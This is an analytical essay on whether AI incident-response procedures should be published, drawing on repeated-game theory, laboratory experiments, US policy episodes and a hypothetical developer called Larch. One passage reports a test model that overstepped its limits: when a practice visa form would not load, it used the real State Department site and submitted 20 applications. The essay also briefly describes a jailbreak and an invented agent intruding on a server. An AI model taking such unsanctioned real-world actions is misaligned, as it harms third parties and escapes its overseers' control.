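| Technology leaders signed voluntary commitments at the White House in September | Criticism; Trump called the agreement "morally" binding, according to ABC News |
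| Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement | Unknown, because the agreement is private |
| Large developers published safety frameworks under California's SB 53 | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |

Only the commitment that the law required carries a known penalty. Developers made the others voluntarily and could drop most of them with little consequence beyond embarrassment.

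### Leaders, followers and open-weight developers

A market leader has the most reason to accept published rules, if its rivals do too. It has the most to lose from a harsh law passed after someone else's failure, and it can spread the cost of compliance over a large revenue. OpenAI has another reason, because it has already suffered much of the bad publicity that disclosure brings. The main drawback is that a leader encounters new kinds of failure first, so it will give more warnings than it receives.

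Common rules can also hurt a leader's smaller competitors. According to NDTV, critics close to the White House say this is the companies' aim in lobbying for them. Lehane anticipates this objection and says the duties should fall only on the few well-resourced companies at the frontier. Khan doubts that this is enough, because audits and compulsory evaluations would become a barrier to a startup just as it reached the frontier. Her objection is weaker for incident response, since calling the owner of a server costs far less than an annual audit.

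A developer that trails the leader gains the most from each warning because it can avoid failures the leader has already had. But it can read whatever the leader publishes without signing anything, and disclosing its own incidents may slow its attempt to catch up. It will probably not sign unless signing is the only way to get the warnings or large customers insist on it.

An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, so anyone can download and run the model. The developer can follow the same rules as Larch while it tests its own agents. After release, it has no logs from copies running on other people's machines and no way to stop them. Z.ai, which releases open weights, told the Future of Life Institute that it can return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, but a rollback doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

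Ya Libnan reports that, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, a hacker allegedly used tools based on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers in a recent campaign against South Korean financial companies. If he ran the models himself, their developers would have seen nothing to report. Lehane opposes turning frontier safety rules into restrictions on open weights, but he expects open models to get closer to today's frontier. As they do, a procedure signed only by frontier developers will cover a smaller share of the agents able to cause an incident. Companies that rent out computing power could report some of the rest, but they would not see an attacker who used his own machines.

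## Why do governments publish some procedures and withhold others?

Both governments and developers need to sign a shared procedure, and governments are selective about what they publish. They readily publish advice for others, but are more reluctant to publish rules that would limit their own choices or reveal what they know. For example, by 1 August 2026 the White House had finished a framework for reviewing AI models before release, but it declined to publish it. Eleven weeks later, NIST, NSA and CISA published the Key Practices for incidents. Because the framework is a testing procedure, it is evidence of officials' attitudes to publication, but not of how they respond to incidents.

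### The framework that stayed private

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409*, printed in the Federal Register, on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, including the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework, which the order does not classify. Under this framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help to choose those partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

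A White House official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. With that remark, the official defended the right to withhold the text but did not explain why the White House would want to. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid comments from outside experts, or something else.

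Accounts differ on who saw the text early. Axios reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* adds, citing Politico, that they commented jointly and asked to keep running A/B tests (comparisons of two versions of a product) during development without government interference, and that the White House agreed. But Semafor reported on the morning of 4 August, when officials were due to brief the industry, that the same three companies and Meta had yet to see the details. These accounts could both be right if the companies commented on an early draft but had not seen the final version. Either way, the three companies helped shape rules that many of their competitors could not read.

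Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies also attended the briefing, but that officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Some of the contents soon leaked. People briefed on the meetings told Mills that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During a review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and officials from several agencies would take part.

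An uninvited developer still couldn't tell from these leaks whether its next model would be covered or how the government would protect its trade secrets. It would have to decide whether to opt in without reading the terms. America's allies had a similar problem, because nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

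On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked for a public framework. They wanted to know which agencies would decide that a model was a security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models could drive customers to Chinese ones. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies.

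Campus Technology points out that a large developer may have little commercial choice about joining the White House's framework, even though it is voluntary, because the government buys AI, funds research and controls exports. If so, the framework would work much like regulation, but without the public text that regulation normally has.

The framework was still unreleased on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The full text is not known to have been released or leaked since then, although officials discussed the tests again at a closed meeting in November.

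### Eighteen days in June

The government had already shown that it could restrict access to AI models without a published procedure. At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, it sent Anthropic an export-control directive about Mythos 5, the company's strongest model for cybersecurity work, and Fable 5, a publicly released version with more safeguards. Within hours, nobody could use either model.

Reports differ on whether the government stopped all access or only foreign access. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) says the government forced Anthropic to take the models down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) is more precise, saying that the directive barred access by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company then disabled the models for every customer to be sure of complying.

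The Commerce Department's later letter supports this account. The letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for exports, including any "deemed export", the legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreigner within the country. The government had therefore ordered a ban on foreign users, and Anthropic responded with a complete shutdown, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign.

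Anthropic complied but objected to both the evidence and the process. The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that no frontier developer could release anything new if the government recalled every model with a jailbreak this narrow. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous the jailbreak was.

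On 26 June, Commerce let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). This explanation gives the next developer very little idea of what requirements its model would have to meet.

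Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game", an informal match in which the players settle the rules as they go. Officials and the company had no shared account of the facts and no standard process to follow. She proposes a standing centre where intelligence agencies and company staff with security clearances would exchange classified information. Participants would know the procedure before the next emergency, though the public would not. Such a centre might have been enough for Anthropic, but its customers, who lost access to the models overnight, would have needed a published procedure.

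### What secrecy protects

The best reason to keep a testing procedure secret is that adversaries can learn from it. Detailed tests of a model's ability to attack computers would help attackers judge and improve their own tools. A developer that knew a test's exact threshold could also train a model to score just below it.

Intelligence agencies also have to protect their sources. If a government publishes an instruction for developers to report one unusual technique immediately, a foreign intelligence service that uses the technique may conclude that someone has detected it. Officials may not be able to explain a decision without revealing how they learned of the danger.

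Secrecy also preserves discretion and bargaining power. Commerce could negotiate with Anthropic for 18 days without saying in advance what would satisfy it. If it had published a test, it would have had to lift the controls once the models passed, even if officials were still uneasy.

The concerns about adversaries and sources justify withholding test questions, thresholds and some case files, but they are much weaker reasons for withholding the names of the agencies that decide, their deadlines or the way to appeal. A foreign hacker gains almost nothing from knowing that a review lasts at most 30 days, which the executive order has already made public. The senators suggested this division when they asked for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary.

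Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the European Union publishes its criteria for classifying AI systems by risk. The comparison is a little unfair to the United States, because the main EU threshold for general-purpose models is the amount of computing used in training, and publishing that number helps an attacker much less than publishing a set of hacking tests would.

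Publication lets companies prepare, as Moor's staff did in the invented case. It also lets allies write matching rules, so that a developer doesn't receive opposite instructions from Washington and Canberra. Legislators can also compare what officials did with what they had said they would do. Courts would be less help in holding officials to their procedures, because the executive order states that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government. A framework published under that order would mostly help Congress and the press check whether officials followed it.

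These considerations may explain why the agencies published the Key Practices but not the review framework. Developers do nearly all the work under the practices, and they can't follow advice they haven't read. Publishing the framework would show outsiders what the government had agreed to do, and only a few companies need to read it for it to operate. A habit of secrecy at the intelligence agencies is a weaker explanation, because the NSA was closely involved in both documents. Two documents can't settle the matter. The agencies also published the practices after a summer of break-ins and two months of complaints about the framework, and they may just have wanted to avoid more complaints.

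### Why a government might give up discretion

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that discretion can leave a government worse off, even when its officials are competent and well-meaning. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built. It announces that it will not pay for flood defences, but once people have built houses there, protecting them is the sensible choice. People foresee this and build anyway. The government makes the best choice available at each stage, yet ends up paying to protect houses it did not want built. A rule against building, or a binding promise not to pay for defences, would have left it better off.

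Incident reports create the same problem. Suppose a government gains 10 points when Larch promptly and frankly reports an incident, because officials can warn other victims, and another 3 if it uses the report to penalise Larch. The government promises beforehand not to penalise Larch, but once the report arrives, doing so would raise its total to 13, so it is tempted to break its promise. Larch expects this and keeps quiet, and the government gets nothing. If the government could bind itself to its promise, Larch would report the incident and the government would get 10.

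A believable promise from the government is worth much more when Larch can hide the incident, as it might from a victim like Services Australia, which did not notice. If the victim is certain to notice, as Hugging Face did, Larch gains little by staying silent, and the government loses less by making no promise.

Publishing a promise makes it easier to believe, but doesn't make it binding. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when an official departs from them. They also wanted changing the rules to be slow and difficult, except in emergencies.

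That exception is important for AI. The argument for rules works when people can foresee a situation and plan around the government's likely response. Nobody has made such plans for an unforeseen emergency, and the rule itself may be wrong. For example, if investigators discovered 40 hours into Australia's 48-hour restriction on Larch that an agent had also entered a hospital network, and Larch needed a week to get it out, it would be foolish to lift the restriction on schedule.

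A procedure can let a government extend the restriction in an emergency. But if officials can declare an emergency whenever they like, they regain full discretion. The procedure would need to specify who can declare an emergency, how long the extension lasts, and when the government must explain itself in public.

The June action appears to have been foreseeable. When Anthropic released Fable, it warned that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that somebody would probably find a broad one eventually. Officials and developers could have agreed beforehand on how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government restricted a model, and what evidence the government owed the developer. Because they hadn't, a developer that finds a weakness in its own model now has some reason to wonder whether it will lose the product if it tells the government.

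### A public charter for secret decisions

The United States has tried publishing a procedure while keeping its cases secret. When a government agency finds a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, it can tell the maker so that the flaw can be fixed, or keep the flaw secret and use it for espionage and police work. Agencies settle such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" are the agencies' competing interests). The process began around 2010, and outsiders knew little about it until the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued and obtained a redacted version of the procedure.

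The White House published a full charter in November 2017. Six months earlier, the WannaCry attack had disabled computers in hospitals and companies around the world by exploiting a flaw that the NSA had kept secret for years.

The charter names the agencies on the review board and makes the NSA its secretariat. It lists what the board must weigh, such as how widely people use the product, how valuable the flaw is for intelligence, and how likely others are to find it. It also sets deadlines, including five business days for each agency to say whether it has an interest in a case. The flaws and the decisions about them stay classified. Flaws that the government learned of under a nondisclosure agreement can bypass the ordinary process, and the public can't tell how often this happens.

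Outsiders could now see who sat on the board and criticise its criteria, but they could not check whether the board followed those criteria. Congress later required an annual public count of the flaws that the government disclosed. The first count to become public was 39, for 2023, as the journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025. Ten of those flaws had been through the process in earlier years. The number of flaws that agencies withheld is still secret, so the 39 could be nearly all of the flaws considered or a small fraction.

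Partial openness should work better for incident response, because the people who receive a promise can check whether it was kept. When the board keeps a flaw secret, the people it puts at risk don't know there was a decision to question. But if Larch promises to call victims within two hours, Moor can tell whether it did. Likewise, if a government promised a developer written evidence within a day, the developer could tell whether it arrived. The government could keep the operational details classified and the main promises could still be checked. The charter's history is less encouraging about how governments come to publish such texts, since its publication took a lawsuit and followed a global attack.

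### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It is to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and critical infrastructure operators, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including Andrew Ferguson of the FTC and Emil Michael, an under secretary in the defence department.

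The task force's first case arrived within days. Anthropic had told the government that a model it was testing could not load a practice copy of a visa form, so the model found and used the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August the model submitted 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force replied that developers must disclose incidents immediately and that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Neither account defines an incident or mentions a penalty for reporting one late.

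The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and put Michael in charge of building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Bloomberg, citing a White House account, reported that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. But two days later, Clayton described incident reporting as a central priority, and the task force was considering making it mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

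By November, officials had turned from threats to incentives. To encourage AI developers to report serious cybersecurity incidents, they urged agencies at a closed meeting on the 12th to limit companies' legal liability for such incidents for the next 12 months, possibly longer. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* attributes this account to an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg. The official said the agencies' existing standards for acting against companies might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

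This is the problem that Kydland and Prescott described, and the officials' answer is still weak because agencies can ignore their recommendation. Ferguson attended the meeting, but his agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents only a month earlier. A developer that reports an incident in the eleventh month would also need to know whether the protection covers that report permanently or expires a few weeks later. Developers could learn this from published terms, and publishing them wouldn't help any adversary.

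On 3 December, the task force met the companies that had signed the White House accord in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The article gives no date for an incident-reporting process, which Michael had been working on for seven weeks, and no draft is known to be public. The task force has until about 12 February to send its recommendations to the president, counting from the adoption of its charter.

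## Does repeated dealing among a few powerful actors favour published rules?

The companies that met the task force in December will deal with the same officials, and with each other, after future incidents. Each party therefore has more to lose by breaking a promise, because the others can respond next time. This helps developers and governments keep to shared rules, but it is a much weaker reason to publish them, except where publication makes breaches easier to notice or helps people agree on what the rules require in unforeseen cases.

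### The same choice, round after round

In a repeated game, the same parties face the same choice repeatedly and can reward or punish past conduct. Suppose that Larch and its rival Alder each have an incident in every round and decide whether to follow a shared procedure. A company that follows it loses c = 2 points, in legal exposure and staff time, and the other company gains b = 5 points, mainly from an early warning. These points, and all the numbers derived from them below, are invented.

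| | Alder follows | Alder doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Larch follows | Larch 3, Alder 3 | Larch −2, Alder 5 |
| Larch doesn't follow | Larch 5, Alder −2 | Larch 0, Alder 0 |

In a single round, each company does better by free-riding, as in the earlier example. This can change if they expect to meet again. Suppose both follow the procedure until one breaks it, after which neither follows it. Let d be the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a company gives to its next-round payoff relative to the present one. If both keep following the procedure, Larch gets 3 now, 3d in the next round, 3d² in the round after and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). If Larch breaks it, it gets 5 once and nothing afterwards. Larch does at least as well by following the procedure when 3/(1 − d) is at least 5, so d must be at least 0.4. For other values of b and c, the threshold is c/b.

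At d = 0.6, following the procedure is worth 7.5 points and breaking it is worth 5. Incidents were so frequent in 2026 that a round might last only a few weeks, and few companies would value a benefit next month at only 60% of the same benefit today. If impatience were the only obstacle, Larch and Alder should have no trouble cooperating.

The same reasoning applies to a government that promises not to use incident reports against the companies that send them. In the earlier example, the government gained 10 points from a frank report and could gain another 3 by penalising Larch. If Larch would then stop reporting for good, the government chooses between 10 points in every round and 13 points once. It should keep its promise if d is at least 0.23. But governments act through officials, and an official who expects to leave next month may care very little about whether companies still report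 incidents next year.

### Breaches that go unnoticed

We have assumed so far that Alder notices every breach immediately. Services Australia did not notice an intruder for almost three months, so we should drop this assumption.

Let q be the probability that Alder notices when Larch breaks the procedure. By breaking it once, Larch saves the 2 points that following would have cost. If Alder notices, Larch loses the 3 points it would have earned in every later round. Today those points are worth 3d/(1 − d), which is 4.5 at d = 0.6. Larch's expected loss is therefore 4.5q, and following pays only if this is at least 2, so q must be at least 0.44. The general condition is:

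d × q × (b − c) ≥ c × (1 − d)

Breaking the procedure saves Larch 2 points. If Alder notices 30% of breaches, Larch expects to lose 1.35 points for a breach, so it breaks the procedure. If Alder notices 50%, an equally selfish Larch expects to lose 2.25 points, so it follows the procedure.

Discovering a breach late can be as bad as missing it. Suppose Alder discovers every breach, but only after one more round has passed. Larch can break the procedure twice before Alder reacts. It gets 5 points in the first round and 5 in the second, but the second 5 are worth only 3 today. The total of 8 is more than the 7.5 it would get by following the procedure forever, so cooperation fails even though Alder eventually discovers every breach.

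False accusations also make breaches harder to deter. Suppose that even when both companies follow the procedure, there is a 10% chance in each round that one wrongly accuses the other and cooperation ends. The relationship is then worth about 6.5 points instead of 7.5, so Larch has less to lose by breaching, and it risks punishment even if it complies. Alder would have to notice at least 61% of breaches to deter Larch, up from 44%.

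### What publication can change

Suppose Larch calls Moor nine hours after its agent enters Moor's server. If the procedure only requires "prompt" notice, Alder may suspect a breach, and Larch can answer that it was checking the facts. If the limit is two hours, they have little to argue about. A clear deadline makes it easier to recognise a real breach and to rebut a false accusation.

However, those gains come from clear drafting, so a text that only members can read would provide them too. Publication adds outside observers such as Moor, whose staff can recognise a late call only if they have seen the deadline. Publication therefore raises q mainly when an outsider holds the evidence, as outsiders did in most of the known incidents of 2026.

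Governments, too, can have trouble telling whether others are keeping their promises. *Information and International Agreements* (Raustiala 2010), a study based on nearly 200 treaties, observes that a lack of information about performance is often a major barrier to cooperation. Even when a treaty is public, its members may not know who is complying with it.

A published duty that nobody checks also does little to change a company's behaviour. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models mandatory incident reporting using the probability that an incident reaches the regulator in a form it can act on. A company's extra incentive to prevent harm depends on that probability multiplied by what enforcement could cost it. The product is close to zero when the duty is narrow, when companies under-report, or when officials don't follow up. Publishing Larch's procedure would likewise do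 nothing about an intrusion that Moor never discovers, and someone would have to inspect Larch's logs to find it.

Publication may have a stronger effect when the government makes the promise. If officials broke a private assurance to Larch, perhaps only Larch would stop reporting, but if they broke a published one, every developer might stop.

### A developer that expects to pull ahead

A company that expects to stop needing its rivals' warnings has little reason to fear losing them. Suppose Larch would weigh the next round at 0.9 if it were sure its rivals would remain comparable. If Larch has a one-in-three chance in each round of gaining a decisive lead, after which the relationship stops mattering to it, its effective discount factor falls to 0.6. If the chance is 60%, the factor falls to 0.36, which is below the threshold of 0.4, so Larch would break the procedure even if Alder were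 certain to notice.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) drops the assumption that the rounds continue indefinitely on the same terms, and models AI developers competing for a prize. In its baseline calibration, the period of fastest progress lasts 18 months when three developers race and 69 months under a common rule. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between racing and coordinating. These figures show only how much a prize could matter, because they depend on the choice to set the strength of the contest so that racing developers spend half their computing power on research.

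In the same model, if every developer published its capability findings at once, all of them would work from the same frontier, nobody could pull ahead, and they would slow to the coordinated pace. The reason to race disappears when rivals catch up, which is the outcome developers worry an incident warning might help bring about. A leading developer would be hard to persuade of this, since it uses its lead to attract investors.

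Actors that expect to fall behind may also stop cooperating. The political scientist Tingley studies bargaining in which one side expects to grow stronger and cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. The more the weaker side cares about the future, the more reason it has to go to war now, even if war leaves both sides worse off. Concern for the future normally supports cooperation, but in this situation it undermines it. Alder might, for similar reasons, do something much milder, such as withholding its warnings or releasing a model early.

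An experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is consistent with this. Two players each choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses the same game, an unsafe choice moves a player forward 1.5 steps and a safe one 1. The unsafe choice also earns more in that round, whatever the rival does. In the first paper's experiment, players who were behind tended to take more risk.

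This race also changes an assumption in the Larch and Alder example, where both companies are better off in every round in which they both follow the rules. In the race, two unsafe players earn 2 points each per round, while two safe players earn only 1, but unsafe play brings a growing risk of losing everything later. A pair that always plays safe can expect 59 points each, while a pair that always plays unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding that loss. Safe play is better for both only if the risk of that loss is above about 13%. I suspect this is closer to how executives experience the choice, because in a year without a serious accident, they see what they gave up by being cautious but no benefit from it.

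### A disaster that both companies fear

Companies may restrain themselves without promising to if they fear the same disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In the Larch and Alder example, by contrast, breaking the procedure hurts only the other company, so the threat of punishment is the only reason to follow it.

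Fudenberg and Koh find that if the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, but lasting restraint is not. If the risk is high, the reverse is true. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, so what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do. A published commitment might be useful in that middle range by shifting those expectations, although their result does not establish this.

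They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds. Alder had the same problem when it discovered breaches a round late.

These papers are about how fast companies develop AI, and none models the exchange of warnings after an incident. Warnings should be easier to agree on in one respect, since a company gives up far less by sending one than by slowing down. But an agent that breaks into Moor's server does not threaten to end Alder's profits, so Alder has less reason of its own to care. The results about racing therefore can't be assumed to apply to incident response.

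### Holding out for better terms

The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1998 that states must agree on a deal before they can enforce it. He modelled the enforcement stage as a repeated game much like the one above, and added an earlier stage in which the two sides bargain over terms. When the two sides expect to deal with each other for a long time, a deal is easier to enforce, but each side also bargains harder because it will have to live with the terms for longer. Fearon thought this might help explain costly standoffs in trade and arms-control talks.

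Suppose Larch and Alder must choose between two drafts of the procedure. One gives Larch 4 points per round and Alder 2, and the other does the reverse. Both get nothing until they agree. If holding out would win Larch the draft it prefers, Larch gains by holding out for one round but not two at d = 0.6, and for up to six rounds at d = 0.9. Being more patient makes Larch better at keeping an agreement, but it also makes Larch slower to sign one.

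Developers and governments have many terms to hold out over, such as what counts as a trigger, whether a government may restrict a company's agents for 48 hours or a week, and who pays for outside reviewers. Publication might make them bargain even harder, because legislators may copy a public text, so a concession in the first version could last much longer than the agreement. The parties could have the first version expire after a year, which would give them less to gain from a long standoff but require them to bargain again sooner.

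### When breaking up isn't so bad

The threat to end cooperation is weaker if both sides can manage without cooperating. After a breakdown, Larch would still have its own monitoring and could read whatever Alder published. A government would still have subpoenas. If this fallback is worth f points per round, Larch loses only b − c − f in each later round instead of b − c. With f = 1 and d = 0.6, Alder must notice 67% of breaches to deter Larch, up from 44% without the fallback. If the fallback is worth more than about 1.7 points, the threat won't deter Larch even if Alder notices every breach.

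The table shows the share of breaches that Alder must notice for cooperation to hold.

| Discount factor | Basic example | With a 10% chance of a false accusation each round | With a fallback worth 1 point per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | Cannot hold | Cannot hold |
| 0.5 | 67% | 83% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 44% | 61% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 33% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 24% | 11% |

For patient companies (the bottom two rows), false accusations are a bigger obstacle than the fallback. This is a reason to spend time on precise wording, even among parties who expect to work together for years.

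*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) examines the fallback problem in pay agreements. In its model, firms combine a formal contract, based on things a court could measure, with an informal promise to reward work that only a manager can judge. The informal promise is a relational agreement, meaning that the firm keeps it because the continuing relationship is valuable. The paper shows that a sufficiently good formal contract can make every informal promise unworkable, because a firm that breaks its word can fall back on the contract. In other circumstances, the two support each other, since better formal measures can make the relationship more valuable and so reduce the firm's temptation to break its promise.

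A law on incident reporting could weaken or strengthen voluntary cooperation. If it guaranteed that everyone heard about the worst incidents, developers would have less to fear from losing their rivals' informal warnings. But it might also create records that made it easier to see who was withholding warnings. Suppose a new law raises the fallback from 0 to 1. Cooperation that used to hold would fail if the share of breaches that Alder notices rose only from 50% to 60%, but would survive if it rose to 70%. Such a law might still do more good than the warnings it displaced, but the example suggests that legislators should include some means of inspection.

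### What people do in the laboratory

Theory shows when cooperation is possible, but people may still fail to cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 participants made 157,170 choices. Pairs of participants played a game like Larch and Alder's for money. In the repeated versions, after each round, the game continued with a fixed probability, which played the part of the discount factor. When it ended, participants started again with new partners. (One or both of the reviewers had co-authored 40% of the papers, but they report that the main results hold without them.)

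The prospect of future rounds had a large effect only on participants with experience. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90% would increase first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in participants' first game, and from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth. Developers and governments are still closer to the inexperienced participants, and they can't start again with new partners when cooperation fails. Joint drills might provide some of the missing experience, although nothing is at stake in a drill.

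Participants also often failed to cooperate when theory allowed it. By the seventh game, they cooperated in 49% of first rounds where cooperation could be an equilibrium, and in 14% where it could not. They seem to have worried about being the only one to cooperate. With Larch's payoffs and a discount factor of d = 0.5, cooperation is possible in theory, but Larch would have to be at least two-thirds sure that Alder will cooperate before doing so itself. If d rises to about 0.57, an even chance is enough. In the experiments, cooperation was more common when an even chance was enough, but rates were high only when a chance well below even would do. A developer could reassure its rivals by publishing its own rules first, or by sending the first warning. Participants whose last partner had started by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next one.

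The case for publication depends partly on whether clearer information increases cooperation, and the evidence on this is mixed. Among the experiments in the review, Aoyagi and Fréchette found that cooperation and payoffs fell as participants got noisier signals about each other's choices. But Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, and later Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, found no fall in payoffs when they made the signals imperfect. Participants adapted by becoming more forgiving. Many waited for a second or third bad sign before punishing, or resumed cooperation after a while. A procedure for AI incidents could be similarly forgiving, with a request for an explanation after one late notice and exclusion only after several. Cutting off warnings permanently after the first breach would be a poor rule when the breach may be a mistake and third parties would suffer.

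### Two, five or more

The number of companies also matters. In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) had participants run imaginary firms and decide how much to produce. Participants knew that higher total output would lower the price, so the firms could earn more by jointly producing less. Markets with two firms showed some collusion. With three firms, output was usually about what theory predicts without collusion. Markets with four or five firms were never collusive, and some were highly competitive.

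*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that later experiments have mostly found the same pattern when firms could not communicate. In one of them, Waichman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between two and three firms when the participants were managers.

If safety cooperation works the same way, the five or so frontier developers are already too many to rely on an unspoken understanding, which would be a reason to write the rules down and talk about them. But a warning differs from a production quota, because Larch can send it to four rivals with almost as little effort as to one. Suppose each of five companies gives each of the others 5 points and loses 2 points in total by doing so. If all of them follow the procedure, each gets 18 points per round, so exclusion is a serious punishment. At d = 0.6, noticing only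 about 7% of breaches would be enough to deter them, provided that all the other companies then shut the offender out. The real benefit would be smaller, since several companies may send warnings about the same fault. Excluding a company whose agents might cause the next incident would also take some resolve.

None of these experiments can show how the board of an AI company would behave. Many participants were students playing for small sums, with fixed payoffs shown on a screen. They did not have lawyers, investors or a rival about to release a better model, and no outsider was harmed if they chose badly. The direction of the results is therefore more useful than the percentages.

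### A club that cooperates too well

Huck and colleagues' collusive firms held back together when each would have gained by going ahead alone. Safety advocates want developers to do the same, though the beneficiaries would differ. The Larch and Alder example doesn't require the procedure to benefit anyone except the two companies. Each would also get 3 points per round under a rule that both keep quiet about intrusions until their lawyers have finished, if that rule had the same benefits and burdens for them. Repeated dealing would uphold that rule just as well, and Moor would be worse off.

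A small club could also keep out newcomers by sharing warnings only among its founders, or by setting entry conditions that only a very large company could meet. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI development could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. A government that joins the club might prevent this, but it might come to rely on the members and defend them.

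This is a better argument for publication than any in the basic model, where a private text would often work as well. If the members publish their procedure and their conditions for joining, outsiders can see whether the rules cover only incidents or extend to prices and release dates, and a rejected company can challenge the decision. The members could still make a second, private agreement, but an outside observer at their meetings would make that harder.

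### Why parties who trust one another may prefer silence

The members themselves may see little need for a public text. Lipson (1991) points out in *Why are some international agreements informal?* that informal agreements are the most common form of international cooperation. A treaty stakes a country's reputation on keeping its word, which makes the promise more credible. An informal agreement is quicker to reach, less public, and easier to change or abandon, and it needs no ratification. Governments also use informal agreements for major matters, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to settle the Cuban missile crisis.

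The legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that states so often weaken their commitments by choosing non-binding forms or leaving out monitoring, when international promises are already hard to enforce. They may partly want to be able to get out. Koremenos (2011) also quotes the scholar Cogan's view that informal agreements can reflect differences in power which states cannot acknowledge formally. A government might privately agree to call Larch before any smaller developer, or to let Washington's view prevail over Canberra's, but either arrangement would look bad if published.

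These are sensible reasons to keep some understandings private, especially in the first hours of a crisis. They apply less well to a procedure that must survive changes of staff, because trust among the people who handled the last incident is of limited use once the duty engineer, the chief executive and the minister have all been replaced.

In 1990, the economist David Kreps gave a reason why even trusted organisations should announce their principles. He was interested in how a firm earns a reputation for treating people fairly when nobody can list every situation in advance. People can compare what the firm did with what it promised only if the situation was foreseen. Otherwise, they may not credit good conduct or punish bad conduct. An announced principle gives them a standard for judging what the firm does in unforeseen situations. Kreps saw corporate culture as partly such a principle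 and partly the way a firm communicates it.

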